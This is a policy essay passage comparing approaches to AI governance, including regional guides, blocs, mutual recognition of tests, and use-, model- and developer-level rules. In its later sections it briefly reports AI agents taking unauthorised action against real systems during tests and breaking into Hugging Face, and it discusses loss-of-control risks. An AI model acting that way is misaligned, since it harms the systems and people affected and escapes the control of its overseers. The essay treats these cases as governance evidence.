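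The guide is voluntary, covers commercial and non-military uses, and does not override any national law. ASEAN (2024) reported in a business bulletin that July that most member states preferred a voluntary approach. Such a guide is easy for states to accept, but they can also easily ignore it. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), a study from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, warns that the light-touch approach could make the guide ineffective. In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out that adoption depends on each member's discretion and capacity.

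Six case studies in the guide describe organisations that already had AI safeguards, including the ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's education ministry. The case studies appeared in the guide's first edition, so they are not evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. The guide's clearest effect is on later texts. Liu regards ASEAN's guides as a shared minimum on which members build different national systems. The guides also leave a large gap on the risks that people who worry about a race fear most. When ASEAN (2025) extended its advice to generative AI, it put these frontier and systemic risks under the heading "for Future Consideration".

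The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, focuses more on development. It gives priority to skills, data, computing infrastructure and African languages, whereas a global text might start with the dangers of advanced models. A model that performs badly in Hausa or Amharic can harm patients in ways that a test in English would miss. But the African Union cannot enforce the strategy. Its 55 members have to turn it into national laws and budgets, and the programme runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge.

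Regional statements on autonomous weapons are shorter and more political. Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration that September, and West African states issued the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024. All three call for a binding treaty. They also reflect the concerns of countries that are unlikely to build such weapons but might face them, for instance if criminals or armed groups acquired them. That danger gets little attention in debates about whether the United States or China is ahead.

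These statements have helped build support for a treaty, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the countries that pushed for one in Geneva. None of the statements bans the weapons within its region, although both regions have done so with other arms. Latin American governments prohibited nuclear weapons in their region by treaty in 1967, and West African states have had a binding convention on small arms since 2009. A regional ban on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent. It would keep the weapons out of the members' armies, but it could not stop an outside power from using them.

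All these texts have some local legitimacy because governments from the region negotiated them. But officials who agree on a regional standard for surveillance may not have consulted anyone who lives under it.

### One institution or many?

Global AI governance is already a regime complex, with many overlapping institutions and none in charge. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, which lists 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine whether a single body would do better.

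| Consideration | Which it favours | Example from history |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the budgets of poorer states |
| Speed and flexibility | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
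| Wide membership or strict rules | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Choice of forum | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property to the WTO; campaigners left a slow forum to ban landmines |
| Coordination | Either | The ozone treaty encouraged gases that warm the climate; separate trade deals grew into the WTO |

Trade talks show how much harder agreement becomes as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The comparison is not quite fair, because the later round also dealt with services and intellectual property, but a universal AI treaty would have a broad agenda too.

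Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that a bad one could be worse because it would block alternatives. They recommended watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own.

The choice between wide membership and strict rules matters most in an AI race. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Any global rules he would sign would probably require very little. Regional rules can be stricter, but if they exclude the United States and China, they won't cover the home countries of most frontier developers.

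Regional agreement can also be slow. ASEAN's members signed a digital economy pact in November 2026 after several years of negotiation, and CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) quotes Singapore's deputy prime minister on how much the members' readiness varied.

### States between the two camps

By the summer of 2026, the international institutions governing AI were beginning to split into two blocs. In July, China launched a global AI organisation to lead the creation of AI standards, and Russia and 28 other countries joined, according to China Economic Review's *An AI alliance* (2026). The following month, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling dozens of countries that they could not join an American-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. Qi and Yin (2026), writing for the Global Times in *US AI take-sides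 push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, called this coercive. The Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper and was unlikely to defend the American position, but a rule against joining both groups does make common standards harder to reach.

Many governments would rather not choose between the American and Chinese AI blocs. *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, describes "swing countries" that gain bargaining power from their position between the two. Kazakhstan attracts both American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot". AsiaOne's version, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), adds that countries may be running out of time to choose freely.

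Tran theorises that a capable country trusted by rival states could shape AI rules by acting as a go-between. Nobody can fully explain what happens inside a large AI model, so governments and customers rely on audits, certificates and incident reports, but rivals do not trust each other's certificates. Tran finds three strategies: South Korea delays its commitments, Singapore works with different partners on different issues, and India tries to change what the discussion is about, as when it used its 2023 G20 presidency to emphasise development.

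Singapore's case fits the theory best because other countries can adopt its AI governance framework. South Korea's case is mostly about chips. It won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories, but by mid-2025 Washington was signalling that it might withdraw them. This shows only limited bargaining power over exports. Tran acknowledges that three selected cases do not amount to a full causal theory. None of the cases shows the United States and China accepting the same third-country certificate for an AI model, which would be the strongest evidence that a swing state can bridge the two camps.

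Acting together might help middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that as a group they can preserve some choice. President Macron told the UN that every region should have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. Auditing is by far the cheapest of these, and it would help even a region that never trains a frontier model.

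### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition agreements could make different rules less burdensome. Each region keeps its own standards but accepts test results from laboratories the others have approved. If a laboratory in Seoul found that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 cases out of 100, a region that tolerates 5 would allow the chatbot and one that tolerates 3 would not, but neither would have to repeat the test. If ten countries each required their own three-week test, one after another, the developer would wait 30 weeks. With mutual recognition it would wait three weeks, which would weaken the complaint that different rules make companies lose the race.

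Mutual recognition can work when regulators trust each other. American and European regulators, for example, have relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories since 2017. It is harder with AI because some test results don't apply everywhere. A test of whether a model can break into a computer gives much the same result in Lagos as in London, but an English-language test of medical advice is weak evidence of how good the model's answers are in Thai. Mutual recognition also doesn't address rules unrelated to testing. Kulothungan and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*, give the example of China's data-localisation laws, which limit what foreign makers of self-driving cars can do there.

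Developers might also take their models to the most lenient laboratory, so the regions would need to inspect each other's testers. These inspections might not be enough between the American and Chinese blocs. Liu observes that governments may start to judge whether AI is trustworthy by where it comes from instead of how it performs. They would then disregard good test results from countries they distrust.

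### A common floor

Unlike mutual recognition, a common floor, meaning a small set of minimum rules that apply everywhere, would stop a region from having no tests at all. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. According to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he was most worried about losing control of AI agents, criminals using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and damage to public trust.

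The first two belong in a shared set of minimum rules because much of the harm could fall on other countries, which the government responsible has the least reason to protect. Public trust is a weaker candidate because governments disagree deeply about which speech is harmful, and a global rule on harmful speech could give censors an excuse.

A minimum standard could also be so low that it changes nothing, or governments could treat it as all they need to do. Framework conventions try to avoid the first problem by starting with general duties and adding stricter protocols later. The UN climate convention did this in 1992, but its first protocol, Kyoto, took effect only in 2005, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A group of willing countries could move faster by making the minimum tests a condition of selling in their markets. The tests would then apply to American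 and Chinese companies selling there, even before their governments signed.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

Governments might accept a common minimum standard more easily if they did not have to agree on why they want it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do in a particular case but still disagree about the underlying principles. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies and religions could support. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose, and note that the AI principles a Beijing academy published in 2019 overlap substantially with Western ones.

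In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose the same method for a smaller dispute, between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. Researchers who disagree can stop working together, whereas rival states may suspect each other of cheating, so the method could work for researchers but fail for states. The weaknesses that Stix and Maas identify apply to both. Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has settled what happens then. It can also end a useful argument too early.

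Suppose American officials want developers to test models before release because they fear hacking, while Chinese officials want the tests because they fear disorder. They can agree on the tests today, but they may later disagree about whether a new model has passed if it is politically harmless and very good at hacking.

Agreements on AI rules are most likely to fail through vagueness. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that requires named safety tests with a promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development". Everyone can sign the promise because it commits them to almost nothing. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong raised a similar objection, that shared norms without shared reasons may become too "thin". Whatever their reasons, officials need to agree on the test itself to avoid both problems, including who runs it, what counts as failing and what the developer must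 then do.

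## Should AI rules differ from use to use?

Governments have to decide what AI rules apply to, even if they agree on how to test AI. Horizontal rules apply to AI in every sector, for example by requiring every organisation to test its systems and keep records. Use-specific rules apply to one application or sector, such as hiring or medicine. Legislators can also write rules for the model or for the company that develops it. Many laws mix these designs. The EU's AI Act is horizontal, but it sorts systems by use and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

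The choice matters because the same language model can do very different jobs. A hospital might use it to draft letters, screen job applicants and help decide which patients to treat first (triage), while an army might use it to rank targets.

| Use | Likely harm | Who can detect it | Adequate test | Existing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | False or embarrassing statements | The sender, by reading the letter | Proofreading a sample | Consumer protection agencies, if a letter deceives people |
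| Screening applicants | Unfair rejections, repeated many times | Someone who can see all the results | Identical CVs under different names; pass rates for each group | Employment discrimination agencies |
| Triage | Late treatment and avoidable deaths | The hospital, by following up patients | A trial alongside nurses, without affecting care | Medical device and hospital regulators |
| Ranking targets | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | The armed forces, often only after an attack | An exercise with the whole targeting process at wartime speed, including planted errors | No civilian regulator, only the military's own testers |

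Errors in letters do little harm as long as somebody reads the letters and nothing important depends on them. But Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people letters demanding money they did not owe. A letter telling a patient that a scan was clear should therefore come under the rules for medicine.

A rejected job applicant sees only their own result and cannot tell whether it was fair, but an auditor with all the results can compare groups. American regulators have long treated a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If the model passed 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.7, and the hospital should have to explain why. But regulators may choose not to use the powers they have. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal outcomes.

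AI used for triage needs to be tested in a real hospital. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, so it could have satisfied a general rule that AI must be tested for accuracy. But in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the internal tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

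### The case for regulating uses

The sepsis example comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for regulating uses of AI. Like Scharre, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as organisations learned to use them. They think most of AI's benefits and risks come from deployment and that regulators are therefore right to concentrate on it.

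Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI arms races might happen, but argue that they are "sector specific" and need rules for each sector. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies all competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore most of the cost. The races stopped once regulation made the companies bear that cost themselves.

The main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did better than Cruise and Uber, which were not. Four companies, including Tesla, are too few to prove that safety helps a company compete, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. The example is better evidence that safety helps when a regulator can take a careless company off the road.

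They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. Harms from job screening are also hard to trace, so employers have less reason than car makers to fix them voluntarily.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race each other in civilian uses of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that deploys it carelessly. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

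### Which use has to hurry?

People who talk about "the AI race" treat all these uses as parts of one contest, but RAND describes a "pentathlon" of five races: to develop AGI, to gain military power, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem and to manage AI's risks. The hospital's letters matter somewhat to the third race and hardly at all to the others. Anyone who says that America must hurry should therefore have to say which use it must hurry, and what harm a month's delay would do.

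Suppose the hospital gains 10 units of value from skipping a month of tests, whether for letters or triage. If skipping the tests causes 1 unit of harm for letters and 100 for triage, the hospital should skip them only for letters. If a politician convinced the hospital that speed was worth twice as much, neither decision would change. The race would have to make speed more than ten times as valuable to justify skipping the triage tests, and it is hard to see how competition with China could depend on one month of triage in one hospital.

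Rules can therefore allow fast deployment where errors would do little harm and refuse it where they would do more. This approach addresses the race argument without denying that there is a race, so officials who disagree about China could still agree on which uses to slow down.

Use-specific rules can spread further than legislators intend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who used a language model just to draft a job description might have needed both. Legislators could avoid this by narrowing the definition to cover only systems that rank, accept or reject people.

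### Four military uses

Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Their reasoning still helps to distinguish military uses that have little in common.

Errors in logistics usually do little harm. If a model orders the wrong spare part, a truck stays in the workshop until someone notices. The army can check the model's forecasts against years of records, so Secretary Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models is reasonable for most of this work. Aircraft maintenance is an exception, because a missed repair can cause a crash.

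Decision support includes summarising intelligence and comparing plans. The main danger is that an officer trusts a fluent summary that is wrong. Testers could give officers cases with planted errors and measure how many errors they catch with and without the model, including when they are short of time. A new model might write better summaries and still make officers less watchful, so the army should repeat this test before adopting each new model.

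Target selection needs the strictest tests of these three uses, because nobody can reverse a strike. It also needs limits on where, when and against what a system may be used, like those in the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons. The rules should depend on how a system is used. If a model proposes a target every minute and a half and officers approve nearly every one, the army should apply the rules for target selection, even if it calls the system decision support.

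AI in nuclear command differs from other uses because nobody can test it adequately. To be about 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 realistic, independent trials without a failure. An army can run that many for a system that manages spare parts, but nobody can stage 3,000 realistic nuclear crises, and simulated ones would include only the surprises that their designers had thought of. Because an error could also kill millions, the sensible rule is to keep AI out of the decision to launch.

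The United States and China affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the people making that decision can still be misled. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles after its sensors picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI system had combined the same faulty signal with other data in a confidently worded assessment, the alarm might have been harder to doubt. Rules on nuclear command should therefore also cover the software used to warn people of an attack.

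The race argument is strongest for target selection, because an army that finds targets more slowly than its enemy may lose soldiers. Rules specific to each use cannot remove this conflict between speed and care, but they can stop officials from using it to justify haste in all other uses, including nuclear command, where getting a false alarm sooner has no benefit.

### Dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use

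The most serious objection to use-specific rules is that some dangers come with the model, whatever it is used for. The hospital would test its model on letters, applicants and patients, and the army would test it on targets. Neither would test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or would try to escape its developer's control, so the model could pass the tests for all four uses and still be dangerous.

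Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that training gives a model these abilities and every product built on it inherits them. They also give recent examples of harm without any deployment, where a rule that began with the first customer would have come too late. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

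Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

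The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, extends this argument. It argues that restricting the best models gains little time because openly available ones are only months behind, and that governments should use that time to make hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to attack.

This is a good argument for screening DNA orders whatever else governments do, but it does not make testing models unnecessary. A few months are useful if defenders spend them repairing software, as they could when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare.

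Their argument is weaker on loss of control. In 2025 they expected a system to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gave it access to important decisions. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face the next year did so during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but so might better controls at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that people can control advanced AI without aligning it.

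Most countries' rules currently leave this gap. Schwab and colleagues examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which they count as home to a frontier developer. They found almost four times as many prohibitions on what people do with AI as on what a system can do, and only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) points out that enforcing rules on individual application developers may also miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over the technology.

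### Rules for models and developers

Model-level rules have to specify which models they cover. California's failed SB 1047 relied mainly on the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025) explains that such thresholds are appealing because they let regulators anticipate large training runs, roughly predict what the models will be able to do, and keep the burden on big companies.

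But training compute is a poor measure of danger. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that spends longer working on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Many small models can also work together on a task that none could do alone. A lower threshold would cover more of these systems, but also more harmless ones.

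A more direct method is to regulate models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that this may be appropriate where the aim is to prevent misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a danger brings a model under the law, developers have a reason not to look for it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to run the tests.

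Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the developer, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They compare this to financial regulation. Regulators watch the whole bank because its failure can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Similarly, an AI company can cause harm in ways that tests of a single model would miss, such as letting a rival steal its methods, failing to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combining two models that are safe separately.

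California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, combines the two approaches (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

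Developer-level rules such as SB 53 fill a gap in use-specific rules but cannot replace them. SB 53 covers disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Ordinary triage errors would not count, however many patients died, and neither would unfair hiring. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not apply to the army's lawful use of the model to rank targets.

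Another gap in the law is that it covers only the largest developers. The lawmakers who wrote it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. This seems likely if cheaper models keep reaching abilities that only the best models had a few months earlier. The law gives society time to prepare for those abilities, but it doesn't stop them from spreading.

Developer-level rules can also be too easy to satisfy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, observes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes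 faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to write every test into law, but a regulator could update the tests without leaving developers to decide what is safe enough.

Even reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers may partly explain why. Schwab and colleagues also cite research comparing the Act with SB 53 that found no duty to report near misses. An aviation regulator would consider that a serious omission, because near misses reveal problems before they cause deaths.

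In July 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for AI developers based on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the act would override state laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports but leave states free to regulate the organisations that deploy AI. This division is sensible, since a model is the same in every state but hospitals and employers already answer to state authorities. But safety would suffer if the national rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

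### What people in seven countries prefer

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, provides the best evidence on whether the public wants different rules for different uses of AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

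The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices when the others vary too.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The difference would have been larger if both proposals had not had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the pairs. The published figures imply that when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 60 per cent of the time.

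| Domain | Aim | Who writes the rules | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Safety | No clear preference | Slight preference for international |
| Policing | Safety | Government | Slight preference for international |
| Warfare | Safety | Government | Stronger preference for international |

People preferred safety about equally strongly in all three domains, but their views on who should write the rules and where the rules should apply depended on the use. This fits a system with some shared minimum rules and different regulators for different uses, although Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask people to choose between that and a single rulebook. Their domains were also so broad that "the workplace" includes both drafting letters and rejecting applicants, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept faster deployment of AI for drafting letters.

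Support for international rules was weaker in the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was also not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Talk of an AI race might explain some of this, but people in a leading country may simply see less to gain from sharing control.

### Which rules belong where

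Use-specific rules work best when the harm depends on the setting, someone in that setting can detect it, and an existing regulator can act. Hiring, triage and most military logistics meet the first two conditions. Hiring and triage also have civilian regulators, while military logistics has the army's own inspectors. A hospital regulator knows much better than an AI agency what a dangerous delay in treatment looks like. Using AI to write letters needs hardly any new rules, unless the letters convey an important decision.

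Minimum rules for all uses are necessary when no single user can find the danger or when the victims live elsewhere. They should require developers to test their most capable models for help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and attempts to escape control. These tests should begin before a company gives a model access to real systems, since the agents in the 2026 incidents did damage before release. The rules should also require developers to secure model weights and report incidents and near misses.

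Military uses need both a shared floor and rules that each army sets for itself. The floor should keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because one country's mistake could kill people everywhere. It should also include a basic duty to test a whole targeting system under realistic conditions, because the people the system might kill by mistake are often foreigners who cannot vote against the government responsible. Each army could still design its own exercises and set its own rules for logistics.

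A duty to publish a safety framework may be the easiest part of the floor to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this in state and international rules. But with only that duty, a company could write an undemanding framework, follow it and still release a dangerous model, so the floor also has to specify which test results would stop a release.
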